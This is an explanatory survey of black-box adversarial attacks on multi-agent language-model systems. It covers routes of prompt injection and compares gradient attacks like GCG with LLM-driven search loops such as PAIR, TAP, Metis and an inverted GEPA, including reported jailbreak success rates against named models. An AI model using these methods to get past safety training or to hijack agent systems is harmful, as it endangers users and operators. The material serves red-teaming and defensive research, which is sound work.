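# Language models as substitutes for gradients in attacks on multi-agent systems

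## Multi-agent systems and attacks without access to the model

A multi-agent system is a group of language-model agents that exchange messages to produce one result. Developers use such systems to write software, trade on financial markets and advise on medical cases. The agents read text from users, web pages and each other, and any of that text may come from an attacker. People who test these systems therefore search for adversarial inputs, which are designed to produce a wrong or unauthorised result.

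The best-known automatic searches for attacks follow a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how a score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, the numbers set during training. An attacker who can only send text to the target system and read its output doesn't have the weights, so they can't compute the gradient. One substitute is a second language model that reads the failed attempts and writes better ones. How much missing information this second model has to make up for depends on how the agents are connected, where the attacker's text enters the system, and how much of the result the attacker sees.

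### Agents and their arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as the combination of a language model that does the reasoning, a set of tools it can call, a memory, and a rule that turns the history so far into the next action. The agent works in a loop of picking an action, receiving an observation from its surroundings and adding both to its history. A multi-agent system has at least two such loops, which communicate through messages, shared memory or a coordinator. A model that criticises its own draft still counts as one agent under this definition, because all the reasoning happens in a single loop.

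In an example three-member quiz panel, a researcher looks up facts with a search tool, a checker looks for mistakes, and a spokesperson gives the answer. Somebody asks which planet is closest to the Sun. The panel should answer Mercury, but the attacker wants it to answer Venus.

The panel's designer can connect the members in several ways. In a chain, the researcher writes to the checker and the checker writes to the spokesperson, who never reads the researcher's notes. In a tree, the researcher and the checker confer and send a summary up to the spokesperson. In a fully connected panel, each member reads the messages of all the others.

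How the agents are connected can matter a good deal. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker intercepts the messages sent to one agent and tries to make the system shift its multiple-choice answer four letters along the alphabet, for instance from A to E. On biology questions, with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o in the AutoGen framework, this worked 93.1% of the time in a chain, 43.9% in a fully connected group and 40.7% in a tree. The targeted agent sat in the middle of the chain, so everything the last agent read had come through it. On a set of programming problems, where the attacker wanted an extra function in the finished code, the success rates were similar across the three structures (95.2%, 96.3% and 90.4%, in the same order). More connections seem to protect the system when other agents can recognise a wrong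 answer, but much less when the attacker only adds something that no agent has a reason to reject.

Attacks also succeed more often through some message channels than others. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) tampered with channels one at a time across eight arrangements. On average, the most damaging fifth of the channels accounted for more than half of the successful attacks.

### Where an adversarial input gets in

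The attacker's text can reach the quiz panel by six routes:

- The user's request: the attacker asks the question and adds text of their own.
- A retrieved document: the attacker edits a web page that the researcher's search is likely to return.
- Shared memory: the attacker gets a false note into the panel's memory, and the panel reads it back in a later session.
- A tool description: the attacker publishes a tool whose written description, which agents read to decide when to use it, contains instructions.
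- An intercepted message: the attacker alters what the researcher wrote before the checker reads it.
- A compromised member: the attacker controls the checker and writes in its name.

Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in text that a model will read. It works because an agent keeps everything in one running context. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that textual markers separate the developer's instructions from a search result, but the model processes the whole as one sequence, and nothing in its construction privileges the instructions over the search result. Of the 37 attack papers they collected up to October 2025, in 17 the hostile text goes in the user's input and in 20 it goes in outside material.

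Real incidents are better documented for some of these routes than for others. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a security organization's list of risks, cites an attack on Gemini's memory and an exploit of a GitHub tool connection. It also lists forged messages between agents, but cites no case of them. Interception is also harder, because the attacker needs a position on the network between two agents, whereas anyone can put up a web page.

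In their review of attacks on agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish an attack's route into the system from its purpose. An attacker who edits a web page, for example, could be aiming for a wrong quiz answer, a leak of private data or an unauthorised purchase. The route affects how much the attacker learns. Someone who types the question sees the panel's reply, while someone who edits a web page may never find out who read it. A search that uses failed attempts to guide later ones needs those replies, so an attacker who plants a page must either find a way to observe its effect or rehearse on a copy of the system.

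### Three levels of access

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates three levels of access to a model. At the first, the attacker has the weights, can observe the model's internal states and can compute any gradient. At the second, the attacker can send inputs and see output scores, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). At the third, the attacker can send inputs but sees only the finished text.

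An attacker loses more than it may seem in going from the middle level of access, with output scores, to the strictest, with text only. Suppose an attempt on the quiz panel raises the probability of "Venus" from 2% to 5%. With output scores, the attacker sees that the change helped and keeps it. With text only, the panel's answer is still "Mercury", so the attacker can't tell that the change helped.

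Black-box access means that the attacker can send inputs and see outputs but has neither weights nor gradients. This covers both of the lower levels. Some authors use the term more narrowly. Wang and colleagues count 28 of their 37 papers as black-box and 9 as white-box, and their white-box group includes attacks that rely on output scores. Black-box attackers also differ in what they know about the system's design. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the agents' roles and how they connect, while He and colleagues assume one who knows only the task and sees one agent's incoming messages.

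### Gradients, and estimating them from outside

Suppose a score is given by f(a, b) = a² + 3b. At a = 2 and b = 1, the score is 7 and the gradient is (4, 3), so a tiny increase in a raises the score about four times as fast as a, and a tiny increase in b raises it three times as fast as b. The gradient also points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. A step of length 0.5 in that direction leads to a = 2.4 and b = 1.3, where the score is 9.66. A step of the same length gives 9.25 if only a increases and 8.5 if only b does.

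Someone who cannot see the formula can still estimate the gradient by trying nearby points. Write x for the whole list of variables, h for a small number, and e_i for a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The finite-difference estimate of entry i of the gradient is

(f(x + h·e_i) − f(x)) / h

With h = 0.01, the example takes three queries. They return f(2, 1) = 7, f(2.01, 1) = 7.0401 and f(2, 1.01) = 7.03, which gives estimates of 4.01 and 3. In general, d variables take d + 1 queries, one at the starting point and one for each variable. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers and so takes 150,529 queries, but the method requires only scores.

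Even this does not work for text. The formula divides by h on the assumption that f is nearly a straight line over that distance, but there is no such distance between two wordings. A pixel can become one per cent brighter, whereas the smallest possible edit to text swaps, adds or removes a whole token, and its effect bears no fixed relation to its size. In the quiz question, replacing "closest" with "nearest" leaves the answer as Mercury, while replacing it with "farthest" changes the answer to Neptune. Nasr and colleagues give this as a reason why gradient attacks on language models remain unreliable, since small changes of wording can have large and unpredictable effects on a model's behaviour.

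### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

An attacker who has the model's weights can get around this problem. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the historical reference point for gradient attacks on text. GCG searches for a suffix, a short run of tokens placed after the user's request, that makes a model begin its reply with words the attacker has chosen.

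It tries to lower a score called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to those words. If a single model stood in for the quiz panel and the chosen words were "The answer is Venus", a probability of 1% would give a loss of 4.6, and 50% would give 0.69.

The model represents each position in the suffix as a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary, 1 for the token in place and 0 for the rest. Real text produces only 0s and 1s, but the model can also compute with fractions such as 0.01, so GCG can calculate how a small change to any entry would affect the loss. This roughly predicts the effect of every possible replacement at every position. GCG usually keeps the 256 most promising replacements at each of 20 positions, draws 512 single-token changes at random from that pool, runs the model on all 512 altered suffixes to measure the true loss, and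 keeps the best. It repeats this 500 times, for a total of 500 × 512 = 256,000 queries for one 20-token suffix.

GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then chooses among them by trying them. Much of its strength appears to come from these trials. When Zou and colleagues tried to make the open model Vicuna-7B produce exact strings, GCG succeeded on 88% of them. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that uses the same kind of gradient but tries replacements at only one position per step, reached 25% with the same number of trials. Two other gradient methods, PEZ and GBDA, produced no exact matches.

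Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) report more recent evidence for the same conclusion in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They adapted GCG to attack agents that handle email, bank accounts and similar tools, then replaced the candidate tokens shortlisted using the gradient with random ones. On two of their four groups of tasks, against the small open model Qwen3-4B, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. This is one small model, and the difference may be noise, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the attack's success came mostly from the gradient.

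Later versions of GCG have also improved on the original, though they all still need access to the model's weights. In a comparison in *Claudini* (2026), the original had an average loss of 4.43, compared with 3.43 for I-GCG, a later variant, and 3.26 for the original with automatically tuned settings.

### What breaks the gradient in a multi-agent system

The most obvious obstacle is closed weights. If the checker runs on a commercial model behind a web interface, only the company running the model can compute a gradient through the checker. An attacker can work on a surrogate, a model or system run locally in place of the target, and hope that the resulting attack also works on the target.

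Open weights for all three members would not give an attacker a usable gradient through the whole system. That gradient is a product of the slopes at each stage, so if one slope is zero, the whole product is zero. The researcher's model computes smooth probabilities, but it sends the checker a sentence. A very small change to the researcher's input usually leaves that sentence the same, and a slightly larger one changes a word abruptly. The slope at this stage is therefore zero almost everywhere.

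Hofer and colleagues found that an attacker's token sequence that works in isolation can split into different tokens inside a longer prompt, so they had to discard every candidate whose tokens changed when converted to text and back.

Language models commonly draw each token at random from their predicted probabilities, so the panel can give different answers to the same question. This noise can cause large errors in finite-difference estimates. If each measured score is off by up to 0.05 and h is 0.01, the estimated slope can be off by up to 10, while the slopes in the example above were 4 and 3.

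Routing poses another problem, because many systems decide while running which agent receives a message next. Suppose the researcher passes its notes to the checker only when its confidence is below 80%. A change in the input that moves confidence from 79% to 81% then removes the checker from the conversation, and a gradient computed on the path through the checker no longer applies to the path the system takes. Li and colleagues make a related point for defenders, who have to run a system to see which of the possible messages in its diagram the answer depended on.

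Tool calls block any remaining path for gradients. When the researcher agent sends a query to a search engine, the page it gets back has no derivative with respect to the query. The same is true of the output of a calculator, a database or a program that the agent runs.

An attacker can still test inputs on a closed multi-agent system and observe the results, as GCG does with its candidates. But GCG shortlists those candidates using gradients, which the attacker cannot compute without access to the model, so the proposals have to come from another source.

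### Counting successes and queries

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. Li and colleagues count a success only when the system answers correctly without the attack and wrongly under it. This excludes errors the system would have made anyway.

Success rates depend just as much on what counts as one attempt. If an input fools the quiz panel 20% of the time and the tries are independent, five tries produce at least one wrong answer 67% of the time. Hofer and colleagues ran four separate searches per task and tested each resulting input six times. Against GPT-5, their most successful attack worked in 4.7% of runs, but on 30% of the tasks at least one of the four searches found an input that worked. The 30% figure is more relevant to a defender facing an attacker who can try again.

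An attack can also do damage upstream despite a low success rate. Mia and colleagues found that planning, memory and tool use can remain unsafe even when a filter has cleaned up the final reply. If the spokesperson says "Mercury" but the panel has stored "Venus" in its shared memory, a measure based only on the final reply counts the attack as a failure.

The query budget is the number of times a search may call the target system. GCG's 256,000 queries run in large batches on the attacker's own hardware. Hofer and colleagues used a similar number, 800 steps of 256, and needed about an hour and a half on one high-end graphics processor. If the target is a remote panel whose three members each respond twice per question, 256,000 queries require about 1.5 million model calls. At ten seconds per question, one after another, they would take a month, and the operator would probably notice. A black-box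 search therefore has to use far fewer queries, so each proposal has to be much better than a random token.

### Two subjects with the same vocabulary

In some work on "multi-agent" attacks, the agents are on the attacker's side. Tree of Attacks with Pruning, the black-box method that Hofer and colleagues compared with GCG, coordinates one model that writes attacks, one that scores them and a target, which can be a single chatbot. Such methods supply the search procedure for the attacks discussed below, but an attack that succeeds against one model may not succeed against a system in which other agents read, question and rewrite what the first agent passes on.

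The other related line of work is older and comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and reward. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on teams of such agents in eight simulated environments. The agents' observations are made of numbers, and the attacker adds a disturbance, below a fixed size, to one agent's observation. To choose the disturbance, the attacker trains proxy agents to imitate the target team and takes gradients from the proxies. The small step h exists in that setting because an observation can shift by 0.01. The method does not carry over as it stands to a panel whose members exchange sentences, because sentences have no equivalent small step.

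## How a language model searches for adversarial inputs

GCG uses a gradient to decide which changes are worth testing. In a black-box search, a second language model, the LLM optimiser, does that job instead. It works inside a loop of six steps:

1. **Propose.** The optimiser receives the goal, the constraints, a description of the target and any history. It returns one or more candidates, each a complete input for the target system.
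2. **Run.** The target system receives a candidate and returns its output. Only this step uses up the query budget.
3. **Score.** A judge, which can be a model or a fixed rule, receives the goal, the candidate and the output. It returns a number or a verdict, sometimes with reasons.
4. **Select.** Ordinary code receives the scored candidates and returns the few that the search will continue from.
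5. **Write feedback.** A language model receives a surviving candidate with its output and score, and returns advice on what to change.
6. **Revise.** The optimiser receives the candidate and the advice, and returns new candidates for step 2.

The loop ends when a candidate reaches the goal or the budget runs out. Many methods merge or skip steps, and one model often does several jobs. Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks, including those by human testers, as a similar four-step cycle.

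### Three rounds on the quiz panel

Suppose the attacker asks the panel which planet is closest to the Sun, adds some text to the question, and sees a reply of a sentence or two. A judge gives the reply 0 for a confident "Mercury", 10 for "Venus", and a score in between if it wavers. The scores below are invented.

| Round | Candidate | Panel's reply | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: states the wrong answer as fact | Mercury | 0 | Drop |
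| 1 | B: attributes the wrong answer to a source | Mercury, but one source disagrees | 4 | Keep |
| 1 | C: asks for the second planet instead | (not sent) | none | Filter out |
| 2 | D: B with a second source | Mercury, with a warning about bad sources | 3 | Drop |
| 2 | E: B with the claim recast as a recent correction | Undecided | 6 | Keep |
| 3 | F: a shorter version of E | Mercury, with some doubt | 5 | Drop |
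| 3 | G: E with a reply to the panel's stated doubt | Venus | 10 | Stop |

Candidate C would have easily produced "Venus" because it asks a different question, to which "Venus" is the right answer. A filter that compares each candidate with the goal removes C before the attack uses a query on it.

A and B both produced "Mercury", so a rule that checks only the answer would score them equally. The judge scores the whole reply, including the doubt in B's. The feedback on B is that the panel considered the source but gave it little weight, so the next version should make the claim harder to dismiss. D and E both follow this advice, but D scores lower than B and E scores higher.

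The search sends the panel six queries, or 36 model calls if each member responds twice. G's success could still be luck, because the panel's answers vary from run to run.

### Learning from scores alone

The attack methods grew out of ordinary prompt improvement, in which a developer looks for an instruction that makes a model answer more questions correctly. An early method was Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The optimiser, itself a language model, received a description of the task, a few examples, and a list of earlier instructions with their accuracies, sorted from worst to best, but no written feedback. At each step it wrote up to eight new instructions, which the program scored and added to the list. The search stopped when the optimiser could no longer improve on the best score, or after a fixed number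 of steps.

Temperature and the number of candidates per step control how widely OPRO searches. Temperature sets how random the model's choice of words is, so a higher temperature lets new candidates differ more from earlier ones. Poor entries in the list can disrupt the search, especially early on, and generating several candidates at each step reduces the harm.

Yang and colleagues also tested the idea on a numerical problem, in which the optimiser had to find the slope and intercept of a straight line from only the pairs it had tried and the error of each. When the error fell as the guesses moved from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of three models to try (8, 4) next. This is close to estimating a gradient from nearby points. GPT-4 needed about four to six steps when the answer lay among the starting guesses, and about 50 when it was farthest from them.

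With instructions, there is no such obvious next one to try. On a set of school maths problems, two earlier instructions that both told the model to work step by step scored 71.8% and 58.8%. OPRO's best instruction scored 80.2%, but the first two scores gave no clue to its wording.

### Adding written criticism

OPRO's optimiser has to infer why one instruction beat another. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients (ProTeGi), which adds an explicit step for this. A language model examines the mistakes a prompt caused and describes what is wrong with the prompt. The paper calls this criticism a gradient. Like the gradient of a loss function, it points towards worse results, so ProTeGi edits the prompt in the opposite direction.

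ProTeGi keeps several prompts at once, called the beam. Write p for a prompt, e for its errors, g for a criticism and b for the number of prompts in the beam. The algorithm is:

1. Start with a beam that holds only the initial prompt.
2. For each p in the beam, draw a small batch of training examples, run p on them and collect the errors e.
3. Ask a language model for several criticisms, g₁, g₂ and so on, given p and e.
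4. For each g, ask the model to edit p so as to fix the problem described.
5. Ask the model for paraphrases of each edited prompt.
6. Pool the edits and paraphrases, estimate their scores, and make the best b the new beam.
7. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then return the best prompt in the final beam.

In the experiments, each group of four errors led to four criticisms. Each criticism led to one edit, and each edit led to two paraphrases. The four edits and eight paraphrases made 12 candidates, from which the program randomly kept eight per parent. A full beam of four parents therefore sent 32 candidates to the selection step, which kept four.

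Scoring all 32 candidates on every training example would take many tests. One of the selection rules, successive rejects, tests every candidate on a few examples, drops the worst, and runs more tests on those that remain. An attacker has even more reason to limit the number of tests, because each one is a call to the target system.

ProTeGi raised performance by an average of 15.3% over the initial prompts on four classification tasks. One task was detecting jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a model break its own rules, so researchers used this written "gradient" for defence before anyone used it for attack.

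### Passing the criticism backwards

ProTeGi criticises a single prompt. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to systems with several steps. In its simplest case, a model uses a prompt to answer a question and a second model evaluates the answer. A model call then describes how the answer should change to get a better evaluation. Another call uses the prompt, the answer and that criticism to describe how the prompt should change. A last call rewrites the prompt.

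The procedure is modeled on backpropagation, which computes a neural network's gradients by working back from the output one layer at a time. In a longer pipeline, each text receives comments from every later step that used it. A pipeline with n connections needs at most n extra model calls per round to produce the comments.

The model can revise a prompt meant to work on many questions, or a single answer to a single problem. Searching for one input that fools the quiz panel on one question is closer to the second case. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this second case by having GPT-4o revise its own programs for hard coding problems, and the share that passed every test rose from 23% to 36%. Reflexion, an earlier method in which a model also criticises its own code, reached 31%.

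*TextGrad* is also the name of an unrelated attack by Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), which substitutes words in a text classifier's input and computes real gradients from the classifier's weights. A "TextGrad attack" can therefore mean either a white-box method that uses numerical gradients or a black-box method that uses none.

### Choosing which candidate to revise

The simplest selection rule, greedy search, always revises the highest-scoring candidate, but it can use the whole budget on small variations of one idea. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several candidates at each step. In ProTeGi's jailbreak detection task, beam search reached an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.85, compared with 0.82 for greedy search.

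In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage for beam search. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, the greedy rule raised the average score by 6.05 points, a beam of four by 5.11, and GEPA's own rule by 12.44.

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) keeps a growing pool of candidates, each a complete set of prompts for a system of one or more models. In each round, GEPA picks a candidate and one of its prompts, taking the prompts in turn, and runs the system on a small batch of examples. A language model then reflects on the prompt, the record of the run, the scores and any text from the evaluation, such as a compiler's error message, and writes a new version of the prompt. If the new version scores better on the same batch, GEPA adds the revised candidate to the pool and tests it on a separate set of examples.

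Those separate tests decide which candidate GEPA revises next. For each example, GEPA records which candidates have the top score. It discards a candidate if another scores at least as well on every example and better on at least one. It then draws at random from the rest, weighting each candidate by the number of examples on which it leads. If three candidates lead on six, three and one of ten examples, their chances of being drawn are 60%, 30% and 10%. A candidate with a poor average can therefore survive because it solved one example that the others did not.

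GEPA's selection rule helps less when an attacker wants one wrong answer to one question. With only one example, the highest-scoring candidate dominates all the others, so GEPA selects greedily, apart from ties. The variety of candidates it keeps matters when the attacker wants a single input that works across many questions.

### Turning the loop to attack

A prompt improver can become an attack with very little change. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score in GEPA, a prompt improver, so that it searched for an instruction that made a model fail. They required the instruction to keep the task intact and add only irrelevant facts. Adding the resulting instruction before each of 30 competition maths problems cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%. Most of the failed responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. The search had found a weakness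 in how the model followed the format, so the drop is poor evidence that irrelevant facts make the model worse at maths.

Researchers had used similar loops against models' safety training in 2023. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in which an attacker model writes a candidate prompt, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the candidate, reply and verdict are added to the attacker's conversation history, and the attacker writes a new candidate with a short assessment of how it improves on the last. Each candidate goes to the target in a new conversation.

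PAIR normally ran 30 such conversations in parallel with three attempts in each, for at most 90 queries. The first attempt in each conversation was written without feedback, so PAIR relied on many fresh starts as well as on revision. It succeeded on 88% of goals against the open model Vicuna-13B, with an average of ten queries per success, but on only 4% against Llama-2 and none against Claude 2.

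PAIR's loop stops at the first success, so every verdict from the judge in the attacker's history is a failure, as *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out. The attacker can therefore learn only from the wording of the target's replies. The paper still uses PAIR's loop to test a defence, with up to ten attempts per goal. Its attacker needed an explicit constraint to stop it from softening the goal into a harmless one that the target would accept, much as candidate C did in the quiz example.

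Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) adds branching and selection to PAIR. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, describe PAIR as roughly a single chain within TAP's tree. Each round has four stages:

- The attacker model writes several variations of each surviving candidate.
- An evaluator model removes those unlikely to work, before the target sees them.
- The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores its replies.
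- If none succeeds, the highest-scoring candidates go on to the next round.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as beam search. With W surviving candidates and b variations of each, a round uses at most W × b queries, and fewer when the first filter removes some variations. Scores run from 0 to 10, and 10 counts as success.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP's branching and pruning separately. When TAP generated only one variation per round, its success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method's, but the search needed nearly twice as many queries. Branching therefore did more than pruning to raise the success rate, while pruning mainly reduced the number of queries.

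### Feedback as a "semantic gradient"

TAP's evaluator returns only a score, so the attacker model must infer what to change. More recent attacks add written advice, which several papers describe in terms of gradients. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) uses TextGrad to rewrite failed attempts, with a judge's score from 1 to 5 in place of the loss.

*MIRAGE* (2025), an attack that plants misleading documents where a system will search for information, compares the best and worst candidates so far. A language model explains why one beat the other and turns the explanation into editing instructions. *MIRAGE* calls the explanation the textual loss and the instructions the textual gradient. For the first comparison, the method cuts down its first draft to make a deliberately weak second one. The comparison resembles a finite-difference estimate, which also compares the scores of two points, but here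 there is no distance to divide by.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Metis*, give the most explicit definition. Metis holds one conversation with the target, of at most five turns in the main experiments. After each turn t, an evaluator model returns the feedback

fₜ = (Sₜ, Jₜ, Mₜ)

where S is a score from 0 to 10, J is the justification for it and M is a suggestion for the next attempt. For candidate B in the quiz example, S would be 4, J would be that the panel noticed the source but dismissed it, and M would be to recast the claim as a correction. Zhou and colleagues call this feedback a semantic gradient and write it as

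∇_sem ≈ E(yₜ, G)

where E is the evaluator, yₜ is the target's reply and G is the attacker's goal. The feedback joins the conversation history, and the attacker model uses it to revise its guess about the target's defences, choose a new strategy and write the next message. No step in this procedure computes a derivative.

Detailed feedback seems to help against harder targets. When Zhou and colleagues disabled this part of the evaluator, the success rate fell from 86% to 46% on Claude 3.7 and from 93% to 72% on GPT-4o, but only from 88% to 86% on Llama-3-8B. Good advice of any kind could have this effect, so the experiment does not show that the feedback works as a gradient would. When they replaced the evaluator with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, the success rate on GPT-4o fell to 30%. Some of that fall may come from different scoring, because the evaluator also decides which attempts count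 as successes.

### The analogy beside real gradient descent

Gradient descent lowers a loss L by repeatedly changing a list of numbers θ:

θ′ = θ − α · ∂L/∂θ

Here ∂L/∂θ is the gradient, α is the step size and θ′ is the new list. In the written version, θ is a text and the update is an instruction to a language model to revise that text using the advice it is given.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, set out the correspondence in order to test it. Let ŷ be the system's output. Asking how the output should change to improve its evaluation stands for ∂L/∂ŷ. Asking how the text should change to produce that better output stands for the chain rule, which multiplies the slopes of successive stages:

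∂L/∂θ = (∂ŷ/∂θ) · (∂L/∂ŷ)

If the output changes twice as fast as the input, and the loss changes three times as fast as the output, the loss changes six times as fast as the input. When the feedback is written, a language model reads one comment and writes another instead of multiplying these rates.

| | Gradient descent | Written search |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A list of numbers | A text |
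| Direction | ∂L/∂θ | Advice in words |
| Several examples | Add the gradients | Join the comments together |
| Earlier steps | Momentum, a running sum of past gradients | Earlier versions, shown to the optimiser |
| Step size | α | No counterpart |
| Magnitude | Length of the gradient | No counterpart |
| Effect of a small step | Lowers the loss | No guarantee |

Halving the step size α halves the change in every number. A model acting as the optimiser can be told to make a smaller edit, but Pryzant and colleagues let it decide how much to change. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a limit on the number of changed words in place of a step size. With GPT-3.5 as the optimiser and Llama-2-7B answering the questions, gradually tightening the limit raised accuracy from 42.61% to 43.75%. A word limit controls the size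 of an edit but not its effect, as the one-word change from "closest" to "farthest" showed.

The length of a gradient shows how steeply the loss changes, and on a smooth loss it shrinks to zero at a minimum. Written advice has no comparable quantity, and a model asked for criticism may give as much for a nearly perfect candidate as for a poor one. A judge's score measures how far a candidate is from the goal, but not how much the next edit will help.

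Magnitudes also make it possible to resolve conflicts between numerical gradients by adding them. For example, (4, 3) and (−4, 1) add up to (0, 4), so the opposing first numbers cancel out. TextGrad concatenates comments from different examples, so the optimiser may receive advice both to shorten a text and to lengthen it, and has to choose between them.

A small enough step against a nonzero gradient always lowers a smooth loss. If the loss is the earlier formula f(a, b) = a² + 3b, then at a = 2 and b = 1 it is 7 and its gradient is (4, 3). For step size α, the predicted drop is α times the squared length of the gradient, or 25α. With α = 0.1, the prediction is 2.5 and the actual drop is 2.34. With α = 0.01, the prediction is 0.25 and the actual drop is 0.2484. The prediction becomes more accurate as the step gets smaller.

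Written advice doesn't come with such a prediction. Its usefulness depends on what the language model already knows about the task, which is also why it can work where a gradient cannot. *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks* (Zhao, Wang and Yang, 2025) gives an example of a loss that is one of two sentences, stating either that the prediction matches the correct answer or that it doesn't. If those sentences were the numbers 0 and 1, the slope would be zero almost everywhere and gradient descent would have no direction to follow, but a language model can still suggest a sensible change.

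The attacker can only find out whether the suggestion was sensible by trying it. Melcer and colleagues call a search naive if it accepts every revision, and validated if it tests each revision first and keeps it only when it improves on the previous version. In the quiz example, the loss is 10 minus the judge's score. Candidate D followed the advice about B and raised the loss from 6 to 7, and the attacker had to query the panel again to discover this.

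## Whether written feedback behaves like a gradient

An LLM optimiser would waste few queries if written feedback identified helpful changes as reliably as a gradient does. If the feedback mainly produces varied rewrites, success depends more on how many of them the attacker can test. Melcer and colleagues tested this question most thoroughly, in a study of ordinary prompt improvement.

The claim under test, called the gradient hypothesis, is that written feedback from a language model behaves like a gradient and that the chain rule applies to it. If that is true, feedback based on wrong answers should produce worse prompts, because it points in the wrong direction. Breaking the feedback into stages, as the chain rule does, should help. Long training on a few examples should also cause overfitting, in which accuracy keeps rising on the training questions but stalls or falls on new ones.

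### How the test worked

Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the questions, wrote the feedback and rewrote the prompts. The questions came from three datasets: GPQA Diamond (expert-level science), Web of Lies (puzzles about who is telling the truth) and Multistep Arithmetic (calculations with made-up operators). Each search used 30 training questions and revised the prompt after every three, so one pass through the set took ten revisions. Melcer and colleagues then measured the final prompt's accuracy on separate questions.

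Each naive configuration accepted every revision and had 30 runs. The validated configurations wrote three revisions at a time, tested them on another 50 questions and accepted the best one only if it beat the current prompt. This used far more tokens, so they had only five runs each.

The standard search used three model calls per revision, which commented on the answers, commented on the prompt and rewrote the prompt. Melcer and colleagues compared it with several altered versions:

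- **One step:** the model saw the same evaluated answers and wrote a new prompt straight away.
- **False labels:** the evaluation compared each answer with a wrong "correct" answer.
- **No labels:** the evaluation contained no correct answer at all.
- **Prompt only:** the model saw no questions or answers, and either reworded the prompt or tried to improve it.

To make the false labels, they moved the science answers to the next option, drew random answers for the puzzles, and added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the arithmetic results. Each question kept the same false label throughout, so a search that learned from its labels would have had something consistent to learn.

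### False labels did little harm

False labels did not significantly reduce performance on any dataset, in either naive or validated search, with either one step or three. Melcer and colleagues repeated the test with a language model as critic. The critic wrote the evaluations, and its own prompt improved during the search. False labels again made no significant difference.

A longer search ran for 100 revisions, or ten passes through the training questions, with five runs per dataset. Accuracy on the training questions was about the same after ten passes as after one, with no sign of overfitting. When the labels were consistently false, the prompts did not start producing the false answers either. A neural network trained on such labels for long enough would normally start to reproduce them.

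Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the useful advice was general, such as telling the model to reason step by step, keep within the length limit, or avoid giving up with "unknown". An optimiser can arrive at such advice from false labels as well as true ones. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) gives a related reason why a search can survive bad scores. When the researchers flipped 20%, 40% and 60% of the outside evaluations, comments on individual turns of the conversation, which did not depend on those evaluations, made up for some of the noise.

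Removing the labels did hurt performance on Web of Lies. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a drop this large if the labels made no difference, was 0.0022 for the one-step search and below 0.0001 for the three-step search. It seems odd that having no labels was worse than having false ones. A possible reason is that the model answered "unknown" too often on these puzzles. A random label would often contradict that answer and lead to advice against it, while an evaluation without a label would not.

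*STEVE* (2026), a method for stabilising this kind of prompt search, reports a different result on overfitting. Accuracy fell when the search revised a prompt over many rounds using only hard examples. This need not contradict the earlier finding, since Melcer and colleagues used all their training questions, both easy and hard. In *STEVE*'s experiments, feedback on failed answers improved the prompt within one round, while training only on correct answers left it worse than at the start. The optimiser seems to need failed answers to work from, even if it can still improve the prompt when given the wrong reference answer.

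### Three steps against one

The three-step structure, which imitates the chain rule, beat the one-step rewrite only on Web of Lies, in the naive setting (p = 0.0037). On Multistep Arithmetic the one-step rewrite may have been better, but the p-value of 0.030 was above the threshold of 0.025, which was halved from the usual 0.05 because each dataset had two comparisons. The other comparisons showed no significant difference either. If the staged feedback worked like a chain rule, its advantage should not depend so much on the task.

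### A strong prompt with a false instruction

One of the best prompts for Web of Lies had eight sections. Melcer and colleagues tested each section alone and the whole prompt with each section removed in turn. Most of the benefit came from the third section, which told the model never to accept "unknown" too early because the puzzles always have definite answers.

That instruction is false, because in some puzzles the clues do not determine whether a person is lying. But these cases are rare, and the model answered "unknown" much more often than it should have, so nearly banning that answer raised its accuracy. Melcer and colleagues call this prevalence hacking.

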